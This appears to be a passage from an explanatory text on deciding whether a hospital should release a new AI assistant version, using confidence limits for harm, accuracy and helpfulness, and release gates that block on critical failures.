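| Harmless | The upper 95% limit for harmful answers is at most 1% | 2 of 300 harmful, upper limit 2.1% | Fail |
| Accurate | The lower limit is no more than 3 points below the current version | +5 points (−1 to +12) | Pass |
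| Helpful | The lower limit is above the current version | +14 points (+6 to +22) | Pass |

The hospital doesn't release this version. A gain in helpfulness can't change that, because the rules never add the three results together. Because the harm rule uses the upper limit, even one harmful answer in 300 is too many. The developers should find out what caused the two harmful answers, fix it, and test the revised version on new questions. They shouldn't keep adding ratings to the same test until the version happens to pass.

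The function can block a release but can't approve one on the harm criterion. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) takes a similar approach. A fixed list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, always blocks a release, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only". Missing evidence never counts as a pass, and a person reviews every result short of approval.

The hospital should apply its harm limit to the current version too. Otherwise, it could reject a new version that gives harmful answers an estimated 0.7% of the time and keep using one that might do so 2% of the time. If neither version meets the limit, the hospital would have to switch the assistant off, or have staff check its answers before patients see them, until a version does.
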